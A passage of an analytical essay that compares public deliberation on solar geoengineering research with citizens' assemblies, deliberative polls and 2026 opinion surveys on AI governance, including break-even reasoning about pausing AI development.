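Hopkins Van Mil says 19 specialists briefed the participants, though the appendix to its report names 21. They included the leaders of all four of NERC's modelling projects. One of these leaders, James Haywood of the University of Exeter, also sat on the oversight group that reviewed the briefing materials, as did Hugh Hunt, who was involved in the SPICE patent application. These people know the science well, but they also benefit if the public supports the research. Another of the four project leaders, Shaun Fitzgerald of Cambridge, said afterwards that he hoped the results would "help foster more support for research" (Noble, 2026, *Broad support for SRM research within bounds, report finds*).

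Noble writes that some of the specialists publicly oppose the research. Chukwumerije Okereke of the University of Bristol, who has argued in *The New York Times* against treating Africa as a laboratory for solar geoengineering, spoke to the participants and sat on the oversight group. An ethicist accompanied the climate scientist at each in-person workshop. The panel seems to have been more balanced than the one that addressed the Australian jurors on genome editing, who asked for more critical witnesses.

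There is some direct evidence that the researchers were persuasive. After hearing from a scientist who worked on the subject, one participant said, "That turned my whole mind in favour of it". Other participants had second thoughts when specialists discussed which countries would hold the power. Hopkins Van Mil did not track how people responded to particular evidence and had no control group, so nobody can say how much the facts persuaded them and how much the speakers did. Ipsos noticed a similar problem in 2010. Opposition to adding iron or lime to the sea softened at the final meeting, held at the National Oceanography Centre, and Ipsos conceded that the location and the mix of scientists could have contributed.

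But briefings do not always produce support. Borth, Hostetler and colleagues (2026), in *Carbon Dioxide Removal Technology Public Forums and Application to Governance Frameworks*, report on two forums, in Boston and Vancouver, that used the same general method as the ones in Boston and Phoenix. The 113 participants felt much better informed about carbon removal by the end, but their opinions of it hardly changed. Solar geoengineering may be different because so few people have an opinion of it before their first briefing, so the briefing helps them form one. Surveys cited in the Centre for Future Generations' *What Europeans think about solar radiation modification* found that over 65% of British respondents had never heard of stratospheric aerosol injection.

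In SRM360's *UK Public Dialogue Finds Support for SRM Research, With Reservations*, Christine Merk of the Kiel Institute said that earlier focus groups, citizens' juries and surveys had "found similar things". This makes it less likely that the result is due to one set of speakers. But Chad Baum of Aarhus University pointed out that most of these studies come from the United States, Britain and Germany. He and his colleagues surveyed more than 30,000 people in 30 countries and found more support for climate intervention in the Global South, so people left out of these studies would not necessarily be more hostile.

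The specialists probably deserve much of the credit for getting participants to take the subject seriously. Briefings are meant to do this, so opponents of the research have more reason to object to the agenda than to the specialists. NERC had already committed to the four projects, and the main task at the in-person workshops was to write principles, red lines and conditions for the research. A participant who thought Britain should fund none of it could say so, but the exercise was not designed to measure how many people agreed.

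### What British funders did

*Public dialogue explores solar radiation modification research*, published by NERC's parent body, UKRI, says that the findings will inform the four modelling projects and future research. NERC also plans to develop a framework for the field with the government and ARIA. So far, these commitments are weak evidence of uptake. The participants' preference for modelling closely matches NERC's programme, but NERC had chosen to fund only modelling before they met.

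ARIA's programme is a better test. ARIA has its own oversight arrangements and strict principles for outdoor work, but no global body exists that could approve its experiments. If it goes ahead with them outdoors, it will have to explain why a national process is enough. The participants' position has some international support. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Working Paper on Solar Radiation Modification* (2026) recommends treating the subject as "a limited scientific inquiry" under globally coordinated oversight.

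### How the restrictions came about

Harvard's experiment, known as SCoPEx, would have released up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon some 20 kilometres up and measured how the particles behaved. In 2021 the team planned a first flight from Kiruna in northern Sweden to test the equipment without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Sámi people of the region, and Swedish environmental groups objected that nobody had consulted them and that the technology itself was too dangerous to develop. Harvard's advisory committee recommended suspending the flight until after public engagement in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation withdrew. The engagement never took place, and in March 2024 Harvard announced the end of the project.

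The forums in Boston and Phoenix had come first, and most of their groups had accepted small field trials. Frank Keutsch, who led the Harvard experiment, spoke at the launch of the forums' findings, according to CSPO's *Exploring Democratic Governance of Solar Geoengineering Research*. But the Sámi had taken no part in the forums, so approval from Americans could hardly answer their objections. Like the patients on the British genome editing jury, the Sámi spoke as people whom the decision would affect, not as a sample of the public.

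In January 2023 the Mexican government announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments, after an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons carrying small amounts of sulphur dioxide in Baja California in 2022. The government cited the lack of international agreements and the company's failure to seek consent from the government or local communities. This is close to what the British participants later demanded, although the government did not ask those communities whether they wanted a ban.

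In 2024, the US state of Tennessee banned the release of substances intended to affect temperature, weather or sunlight. Florida and Louisiana passed similar laws in 2025. Florida, which had previously licensed weather modification, now treats it as a felony punishable by up to five years in prison and fines of up to $100,000. Some supporters of these laws cited the false "chemtrails" theory, which holds that the trails behind aircraft are part of a secret spraying programme.

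The state legislatures debated their bills as usual, and neither they nor the Mexican government convened a mini-public first. SPICE is the only case in which lay people deliberated about the specific experiment that was later stopped, and they were willing to let it proceed.

### Permission and prohibition

Deliberating groups have thus repeatedly given conditional permission, while ordinary politics has produced several outright bans. People may become more open to the research once they understand it. *Public concerns about solar geoengineering research in the United States*, which used 64 interviews, ten focus groups and a survey of 3,076 people, offers some support for this explanation, since it found more opposition than support in the public's first impressions. The deliberating groups also included believers in secret spraying. An observer in 2018 noted one man who seemed to think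 that the government was already manipulating sunlight, but his group still wrote a research plan.

But the British dialogue of 2025 is not directly comparable with the bans in Florida, Tennessee and Louisiana, because it was mainly about computer modelling, which remains legal in those states. The bans forbid releasing substances outdoors, which many people in the dialogue were also uneasy about. Someone could consistently support all of NERC's projects and vote for Florida's ban.

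The forums and the state bans also involved different people and stakes. Nobody has held a comparable forum in Tennessee, Florida or Louisiana, and the Boston and Phoenix forums took place years before the bans, when the subject was less politically charged. The participants were volunteers who reached nonbinding conclusions, while legislators answer to voters who may be angry about chemtrails. Research funders and universities organized or commissioned the deliberations, and they tend to do so when they are already considering the research, whereas a government that wants a ban has little reason to pay for a deliberation.

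Treating the bans as typical of ordinary politics is also selective, because British ministers and public agencies have allowed tens of millions of pounds of research without asking a mini-public for permission.

Florida's law and a strict reading of the British conditions would both stop a balloon experiment now, but they differ most clearly in what would allow the work to resume. Under the British conditions, researchers could try to win the support of people living nearby and press for an international body to review their plans. In Florida, they would have to persuade the legislature to change the law.

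## Assemblies and deliberative polls on AI: what they were asked and what they answered

Participants in the British dialogue on solar geoengineering could write red lines for the research itself. Mini-publics on AI have mostly considered how systems are used, such as when an employer or a county office should rely on one, or how a chatbot should treat its users. A rule that a person must check every rejected benefits claim does not limit which models companies may train or release. No randomly selected group appears to have voted on a ban, a pause or a limit on how powerful models may become, although some participants raised the subject themselves.

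### Algorithms that make decisions about people

The first national assembly on AI in the United States met in October 2023. According to Brookings, the political scientist Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University ran it with the Center for New Democratic Processes. In *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, Zhang (2024) reports that 40 randomly selected residents of 21 states met by videoconference over eight days and questioned eight computer scientists and AI ethicists.

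George Washington University's *Public Opinion on AI* lists the subjects of the US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence as risk assessment, accountability and the potential harms of AI in government administration, health care, search and face recognition, so "high risk" did not mean catastrophic. Most participants wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to determine who is accountable when an AI system causes harm. They also agreed that a system that violates people's rights does serious harm even if it is "technically correct". A company could not answer this objection by making its face recognition more accurate, but the objection is still to particular uses of AI. The assembly was a research project, and Zhang could only urge federal agencies to hold others like it.

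Two years later, the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford, which James Fishkin directs, asked a national sample to deliberate on Colorado's 2024 consumer protection act for AI. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the act covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, not generative AI such as chatbots. In October 2025, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, as well as consumers' rights and the legal duties of companies that develop or deploy these algorithms. The national control group had 273 members and the Colorado control group had 67.

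The control groups make this poll stronger evidence than most of the genome editing and geoengineering exercises, but the Colorado sample is small. If about half of each group supported a proposal after the discussion, the Colorado participants would have to differ from their control group by about 18 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation, compared with about 9 points for the national groups. Comparing each person's answers before and after the discussion can detect smaller shifts.

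The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but the legislature delayed it until the end of June, and a state working group drew up a framework for changing it, GovTech reported. In Birkeland's *AI policy group makes recommendations on implementing state's first-of-its-kind 2024 artificial intelligence* (2026), one legislator said his priority was that consumers could see a decision and correct it. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law But the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes the new version. Companies that use these algorithms no longer need a detailed risk management policy or a lengthy impact assessment, and existing discrimination law replaces the special duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Within a year, some of the duties that the participants had discussed no longer existed. The working group probably influenced the rewrite far more than the poll did.

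*Deliberating the algorithmic future* describes a citizens' jury in Brussels on an even narrower subject, the use of AI to share out electricity during brownouts. A specific case gives jurors something definite to judge, but a juror who would never let an algorithm decide which district loses power has taken no position on whether a company should train a more powerful model.

### Meta's Community Forums

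Meta has held a series of deliberative polls, which it calls Community Forums, with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. A forum in 2022 dealt with bullying in virtual reality. The next, in October 2023, was about AI chatbots and had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes how they considered proposals on ten questions, such as which sources a chatbot should draw on, whether it should use a person's past conversations, and how human it should seem. The question closest to a prohibition was whether people should be allowed to use chatbots for romantic relationships, but Meta could enforce the answer by changing the rules for one product.

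A third forum, in October 2024, covered AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey considered 19 proposals, with around 1,000 more in control groups. Participants wanted to choose actively whether an agent remembers their behaviour. They also wanted agents to ask clarifying questions first, and were less comfortable with an agent that completes tasks on its own without making clear what it is doing.

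These preferences limit what agents may do unsupervised, but the safeguard is the user's knowledge and consent, which works when the user is the person at risk. It would not protect the owners of a computer network if a user knowingly told an agent to break into it. Catastrophic risks mostly fall on people who never agreed to them, and Meta's questions did not cover those risks.

In both forums, participants ended with more positive views of AI. After the 2023 forum, the views of AI users and non-users were also closer together. In 2024, fewer participants thought proactive agents were intrusive, and more thought agents help people be creative. In Turkey, the share of participants who had used AI tools rose from nearly 70% to 84%. The control groups make it unlikely that the news caused all of these changes. Participants also understood some facts about AI better by the end, though technical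 points such as why chatbots make things up remained difficult.

The latest forum, on wearable devices with built-in AI, had 300 participants in the United States and 250 in India, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*. Stanford REAP reports that participants in both countries strongly supported user control over data collection but differed on how much oversight they wanted from governments and other institutions.

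### An industry-wide forum on agents

In November 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab extended the format beyond Meta, holding a forum on AI agents with Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. It had 503 participants from the United States and India. The lab's *People Shaping AI* says participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became open to riskier tasks if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural norms instead of guessing.

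This is a conditional permission, much like those citizens gave to genome editing and geoengineering research. The condition here is easier to meet, however, because it requires an approval button, which a company can add itself, rather than a global regulator.

The companies welcomed the results without saying what they would do differently. Joelle Pineau of Cohere said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which suggests that Cohere found little to disagree with. The lab planned another forum for 2026 with more companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build many of the most capable models, did not take part in 2025.

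### What company sponsorship affects

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy by 2024. Academics and non-profit organizations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for the industry-wide forum, which gave some protection against the risk that sponsors could slant them. Participants in a Swiss assembly without a company sponsor also warmed to AI, so corporate money is not needed to explain why people did.

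It is harder to keep a sponsor's interests out of the choice of questions. Meta has good reason to ask people whether they want reminders about what an agent remembers, but little reason to ask whether it should stop training larger models. A control group cannot correct for this, because its members answer the same questionnaire. Meta is fairly open that its forums are meant to "improve the experiences people have across Meta’s technologies". Democracy Technologies reported that when Meta announced the 2023 forum, its policy chief Nick Clegg wrote of involving people in developing the "guardrails that AI systems operate within", but the systems were going to be built whatever the public said.

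Participants seem to judge sponsors mainly by what happens afterwards. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that helped run Meta's pilot forums, found that a clear majority of participants wanted the company to use such processes for a range of decisions, provided it acted on the results. Zhang recommends that American research foundations use public money to pay for assemblies and their evaluation, so that they are independent of corporate interests. This would remove the commercial motive, but the foundations would still have to allow awkward questions.

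### Forty citizens in French-speaking Switzerland

The Swiss assembly of November 2025 had the most open brief of these processes. Its members chose their own issues, so they were free to propose a pause. The AI Center of EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, organized the assembly with the University of Geneva, and Demoscan, a Swiss association, designed the discussions.

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains unusually clearly how the organizers recruited members. They wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses and received 734 completed questionnaires. Of the respondents, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. University graduates made up 44% of the respondents and 49% of these volunteers, so the organizers used a weighted draw, which reduced their share to 37.5% of the 40 members. People on the political right were also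 less likely to volunteer, and the draw corrected this only slightly.

In the questionnaire, some 63% of respondents were already very or extremely concerned that AI systems could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 70% wanted public authorities to regulate AI development strictly. Yet none of the assembly's 20 proposals would stop or slow AI development. Members asked for a federal AI office, a label for human-made work, a right for authors to refuse AI's use of their work, and a task force on cybercrime. Their toughest proposals were a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and legislation with an independent body to audit ethical compliance.

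The preamble goes further, saying that AI may be developing too rapidly for the pace of politics and calling for "limiting the autonomous decision-making capacity of AI systems". Read literally, this is a call to limit a capability, and the strongest from any of these groups. But the organizers compiled the preamble from spontaneous remarks at the end of the assembly, and it does not specify a limit. The quoted sentence also says that members do not want AI to make decisions in their place, so they may have meant only that people should keep control over certain decisions. That would leave companies free to build more autonomous systems.

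There is little evidence that the assembly's members considered a pause and rejected it. The assembly's two politicians discussed digital sovereignty, data security and regulation, and Marcel Salathé of the host centre introduced the technology. The report does not mention anyone who came to argue for slowing AI down. Members may also have felt that Switzerland could do more about labels and retraining than about models that companies train in California.

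The host's influence is easier to see in the assembly's request for lasting public funding for AI research. It named EPFL as a possible recipient, along with Apertus, a language model that EPFL helped develop. The members may well have meant it, since 57% of those who answered the questionnaire trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies. But they made the request after four days as EPFL's guests, and it would have been more convincing if they had met elsewhere.

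In the exit survey, members rated the organizers highly for neutrality and on average reported a more favourable view of AI than before, though there was no control group. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* offers the report as "a compass for policymakers", but they are free to ignore it, and no public authority had commissioned the assembly or promised to respond.

### Snohomish County's rules for its own offices

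Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held an assembly in the spring of 2026 after journalists revealed that city officials in Washington state were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy. Everett Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* says two county councillors, Nate Nehring and Jared Mead, suggested the topic. The question was "How should your local government use AI?", according to National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. An earlier announcement, National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, added that the aim was to make services "more effective and efficient". Both versions assume that the county will use AI, though members could recommend whatever they wanted.

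The organizers mailed 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organizations and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports 40 members, the planned number, but KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports 29. The voting supports the lower figure. A recommendation needed 80% to pass, and one failed with 79%, which is possible with 29 voters (23 votes) but not with 40.

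That recommendation was to use AI as a tool for employees, not to replace whole departments or types of job. If all 29 members voted, it failed by a single vote. The 35 recommendations that passed include rules that humans always make the final decisions, staff disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, and residents have legal recourse if their data leaks. Members also asked for an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees, which would classify each AI system by risk. *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, by Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for direct democracy, adds that the county should test new systems in pilot projects before using them widely.

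During the discussions, one group proposed that the county stop using any system whose audited error rate is above 15%. Others thought the limit should be closer to 5%. A rule like this is more useful to officials than a call for "responsible AI", because they would know when to stop using a system. But it tests reliability, so a system that was dangerous because it worked extremely well would pass.

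Some members would have gone much further. Hillary Moralez told KNKX that she had arrived hoping to "basically just stop everything", but came to understand that this was "completely not an option". The published accounts don't settle why. Other members may have persuaded her, since she also came to see how AI could help with translation. She may equally have noticed that the county was already using AI in its 911 call centre and licence plate cameras, and had asked for advice on how to continue.

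Jessica Rhodes, who described herself as "very against AI", complained that facilitators kept steering members away from the environmental effects of data centres. Jillian Youngblood, who directed the project, replied that the assembly had to concentrate on what the county controls directly. Rhodes and a few others wrote their own environmental recommendations, unpaid and outside the sessions, and after some argument the facilitators added them to the final report as an appendix. Members of other assemblies have rarely got around the organizers' agenda in this way.

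The county council made a firmer commitment than was made in Switzerland, agreeing beforehand to receive the recommendations officially and respond to them. The members presented their report on 8 July, and councillors said they would consider turning recommendations into law. Mead expected some ideas to be "crazy and unimplementable" and others to be awesome. The council can adopt most of the recommendations on its own authority because they concern its own offices.

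### Public input for OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2023 the companies building the most capable models also tried asking the public. The non-profit Collective Intelligence Project had large ambitions for such exercises. Its *Alignment Assemblies* lists "how and when to release models" and what counts as appropriate risk among the decisions made by too few people.

The Collective Intelligence Project ran a more modest process with OpenAI that June. A representative sample of 1,000 Americans gave their views on what mattered most in making AI safe for the public. They could add statements or choose between two existing ones, and software ranked the statements by how often they won. According to the project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), the organizers wanted to find out which risks OpenAI and others should develop tests for. Apart from six people who attended a roundtable with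 OpenAI, the participants did not deliberate with one another, so the process was closer to an interactive survey than to a mini-public.

The top-ranked of the 136 statements was a wish that people understand AI and not rely too heavily on something they don't understand. A call for sufficient regulation came second, and a call to scrap regulation and let AI "run wild" came last. The report's conclusion that people "categorically reject" a Wild West is too strong, because this kind of ranking shows which statements people prefer to others, not how many people agree with each. The ten statements about advanced AI, such as systems that take over or develop survival instincts, ranked third on average among the kinds of risk, behind misuse and unreliable performance.

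One participant wrote that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". The organizers removed this statement before anyone could vote on it, under a rule they had set in advance against statements they could not act on. The rule made sense for a project about designing tests, since no test corresponds to giving up AI. But because of it, the other participants never saw the only recorded proposal for a complete ban. If they had voted on it and it had finished near the bottom, the organizers would have had evidence that the public rejects a ban.

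OpenAI kept its promise to attend the roundtable and to consider and respond to the report. In its response, the company agreed that overreliance needs more thorough evaluation and pointed to work already under way. It did not individually accept or reject the six recommendations, which included sharing data on how people use its models.

OpenAI also paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of gathering public input through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes a method from this period in which people state their views online and a ranking picks out the statements that appeal to people who otherwise disagree. GPT-4 turns these points of agreement into draft clauses, which experts and the public revise before a final vote. The method could in principle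 produce a rule about releasing models, but the grants were for building such tools and did not commit OpenAI to any particular decision. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

Anthropic trains its model Claude on a "constitution", a document that sets out how the model should behave. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on principles they gathered from about 1,000 Americans. Landemore reports that this model's outputs were less biased in some areas than those of the model trained on the company's own constitution. This is decent evidence that public input doesn't have to make a model worse.

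Anthropic did not adopt the method. A small internal team wrote the new constitution it published in January 2026, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. In 2025 the company had used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 users how they used AI and what they hoped for from it, but the public did not help write the constitution. Public participation would have shaped only how a model behaves once it exists. People could have decided that Claude should refuse to help with a cyberattack, but not whether Anthropic should build a model capable of one.

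*Democratic AI is Possible* proposes the "Democracy Levels" framework for judging how democratically decisions about AI are made. None of the company projects would rate highly on any sensible scale, because the companies kept the final decision every time. Governments have not necessarily listened better. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined how Australia, Colombia and the United States invited public comments on AI risks, and found that policymakers were not responding to them.

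### Who would ask about a pause

Organizers usually choose a question that their sponsor can act on. This is good practice, and it is why Snohomish County may change some of its rules. But a county cannot stop a company from training a model, so it has no reason to ask residents whether companies should train models. National governments could legislate, but none of them commissioned these processes. The remaining sponsors, the companies, could limit their own models but asked about other things.

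A self-selected group did discuss a pause. Project Save the World, a Canadian peace project, held an "AI Risk Inquiry" whose members met weekly to discuss articles and videos on AI. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* describes them as people concerned about the possible risks and lists whether AI seriously threatens humanity among the questions they faced. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* reports that they thought developers would ideally pause until they had changed the basic design of AI, but judged this "unrealistic" because important projects already relied on the technology. They asked for global regulation instead. These volunteers were not a sample of the public, so their conclusions do not show what an assembly would decide. But the inquiry suggests that organizers should ask separately whether a pause is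 desirable and whether it is achievable, since a single vote would mix the two.

In a Harvard policy brief, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal ask whether the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, is "the kind of aim democracies should allow." Pollsters have already asked ordinary samples a similar question, as in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The question is not hard to write, but the processes in the table asked participants for something else.

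| Process | Question | Strongest limit endorsed | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Public Assembly, 2023 (40 people) | What are the risks of AI in four areas, and who is accountable? | Agencies and courts, not developers, decide who is accountable for harm | Research project with no official commitment |
| Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI, 2023 (1,000) | What should people make sure of in making AI safe? | "Sufficient regulations" ranked second of 136 statements | OpenAI responded but did not take up the recommendations one by one |
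| Public constitution with Anthropic, 2023 (about 1,000) | Which principles should a model follow? | Rules for the model's behaviour | Anthropic trained a test model, then wrote its 2026 constitution internally |
| Meta forums on chatbots and agents, 2023 and 2024 (1,545 and about 900) | How should chatbots and agents treat their users? | User consent and transparency | Meta kept the decisions and held further forums |
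| Colorado law poll, 2025 (202 and 52) | What duties should apply to algorithms that make decisions about people? | The agenda covered only such duties | The state narrowed the law, probably for other reasons |
| Industry-wide forum, 2025 (503) | How should companies develop and deploy agents? | User approval before an agent completes a high-stakes action | Companies welcomed the findings without naming changes |
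| Swiss assembly, 2025 (40) | Open: members chose the issues | A preamble calling for limits on AI's autonomous decision-making | No official commitment |
| Snohomish County, 2026 (29) | How should the county use AI? | Humans always make the final decisions | The council promised a response and may legislate |

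## How people weigh catastrophic risk against benefits

No mini-public has voted on whether to pause AI development, but pollsters asked thousands of Americans versions of that question in 2026. A careful respondent would have to compare the harm a delay might prevent with the benefits it would postpone. The calculation is simple, but reasonable people can disagree about every number in it.

### The break-even calculation

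Suppose a government can delay a powerful AI system by two years. The delay is worthwhile if Δ*p* × *L* > *B*, where Δ*p* is the amount by which the delay lowers the probability of a catastrophe, *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *B* is the benefit people forgo by waiting. The delay breaks even when it lowers that probability by *B*/*L*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200,000 people die because the delay makes new medicines arrive two years late. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the delay has to lower its probability by 0.0025 percentage points, or 1 in 40,000, to prevent as many expected deaths as it causes. If the catastrophe would kill 10 million people, the delay has to lower its probability by 2 percentage points, or 1 in 50. Two people who disagree only about the size of the catastrophe can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the delay.

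The case for a restriction depends on how much it would lower the probability of catastrophe, not on how high that probability is. Someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone and that a pause would halve it has a very strong reason to support the pause, while someone who puts the chance at 20% but expects a pause only to give a more reckless rival the lead has none. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a race between a leading AI developer and a follower, shows how much the rival's behaviour can matter. In its baseline, the probability of a global catastrophe is 80% if both race, 29% if only the leader pauses, and 6.7% if both pause for two years. If AI takes twice as long to advance at full speed, the figures become 87%, 49% and 26%. These falls are far above either break-even point, but they depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

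The benefits could also be much larger than 200,000 lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might prevent most of the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur each day. If it prevented all of them from the day it arrived, delaying it by two years would result in about 124 million more deaths. To break even, the delay would then have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by about 1.6 percentage points, more than 600 times the earlier figure.

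### What a count of lives leaves out

This calculation counts a death at 85 the same as a death at 5, although delaying a cancer drug mostly harms older people and extinction would kill every child. It also leaves out illness, income and the people who would have been born later. It does not account for consent, which matters if the people who would gain from AI are not the ones who bear most of the risk.

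Economists and philosophers have tried to include some of these things, with very different results. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Under these assumptions, launching it immediately rather than never increases life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. By contrast, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that society should develop transformative AI only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%. It assumes a planner who dislikes risk, discounts the future at 3% a year and expects AI to raise economic growth to 30% a year.

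Most of this gap comes from what is included in each model. In Bostrom's simplest model, a 3% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 42 years, slightly better than a certain 40. Many people would refuse that gamble because it carries a 97% chance of dying at once. Bostrom also leaves out future generations and doesn't present the result as a final verdict. When he allows for safety research that gradually lowers the risk, waiting is often the best choice in his model, though usually for less than ten years. Someone could therefore accept most of his reasoning and still tell a pollster that AI companies should slow down.

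*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from what governments already pay to reduce the risk of death. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. Jones also estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. This is useful evidence of how a frightened country responds to deaths it can see, but it is less useful for predicting how a country would respond to the risk of an AI catastrophe, which nobody has seen.

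Experts can in principle estimate how much safer a delay would make AI, but they have no special authority on how much a distant life is worth or which gambles people should accept. Under Kitcher's division of labour between scientists and citizens, the public should make those judgments.

### What Americans told pollsters

In September 2026, Quinnipiac and CBS News polled American adults roughly a week apart about the pace of AI development. CBS asked what US companies should do "with regard to the speed of A.I. research and development". Quinnipiac asked respondents which of four positions came closest to their own view. Hendrix gives the wording and results of both polls.

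| Quinnipiac option | Share | CBS News option | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" | 30% | "Stop development" | 12% |
| "should slow down developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" | 47% | "Slow down development" | 43% |
| "should keep developing powerful AI systems at the current pace" | 14% | "Keep the current pace of development as it is now" | 37% |
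| "should move faster in developing powerful AI systems" | 5% | "Speed up development" | 7% |

Only Quinnipiac's first two options came with a reason and an end point. A respondent who wanted companies to evaluate safety but carry on at the current pace had no option that said so. "Stop" in Quinnipiac's question meant a moratorium that would end when someone could evaluate the systems, while in CBS's it could easily mean a permanent ban. Quinnipiac asked only about "powerful" systems, but CBS's wording also covered AI for weather forecasts and cancer scans.

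These differences probably explain much of why more than twice as many people chose "stop" in the Quinnipiac poll, since the 18-point gap is too large for chance. But neither pollster randomly assigned people to the two wordings, so nobody can say which difference mattered most. CBS News reported in the headline of *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) that Americans want to slow development but not stop it, which fits Quinnipiac's figures less well.

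Other pollsters asked whether AI is moving too fast, but not what should be done about it. In October, 71% of registered voters told The Economist and YouGov that it was advancing too quickly. In the September survey by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre, 64% of adults said it was developing too fast. Fox News had found 59% in January. The YouGov question mentioned only "too quickly" and "too slowly", though 21% said the pace was about right. The other two questions included that option, which 27% chose in the AP-NORC survey and 33% in the Fox News poll.

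Offering only two options can produce even larger majorities. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Voters who were content with the current pace had to choose one of the two, and "careful" sounds more moderate.

### Costs without quantities

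Pollsters sometimes mention a drawback without saying how large it is. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slow development. A supporter might have imagined a delay of two weeks or ten years. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but this doesn't show how likely they thought that threat was or whether they expected the standards to reduce it.

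*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. People rated each goal separately, so they could call all of them very important without choosing between them. The ratings suggest which goal people would favor if the goals conflicted, but not how much innovation they would give up.

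When a pollster does ask for an overall judgement, the public looks much more divided. Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) found that 35% thought the benefits outweigh the risks, 37% disagreed and 27% took neither side. In a June survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), almost half of Americans rejected the view that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits. People who hold that view would not use a break-even calculation, because no benefit could change their minds.

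Distrust may also explain some of the support for slowing down. Nearly three-quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that Americans were less likely to support regulating AI if they trusted companies to develop it safely, and more likely to support regulation if they saw more risk. A respondent who says companies should slow down may therefore be objecting to who builds AI, and might accept the same pace from a public laboratory.

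### Polls from campaigners

Some of the most detailed polls come from groups that want stricter rules. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organized the 2023 open letter requesting a pause, found that just under two-thirds of US adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that more than two-thirds of US voters agreed with a proposal in Congress to pause AI development until guardrails exist and to ban superintelligence completely. Someone who wanted the pause but not the permanent ban could have agreed with the proposal, so the figure does not measure support for either part alone.

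Campaigners' polling data can be informative, even though campaigners have an interest in publishing large majorities. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), for example, shows how much support for a ban depends on the alternative. In June 2026, the institute's pollsters asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies for advanced AI.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
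|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Mandatory standards or ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

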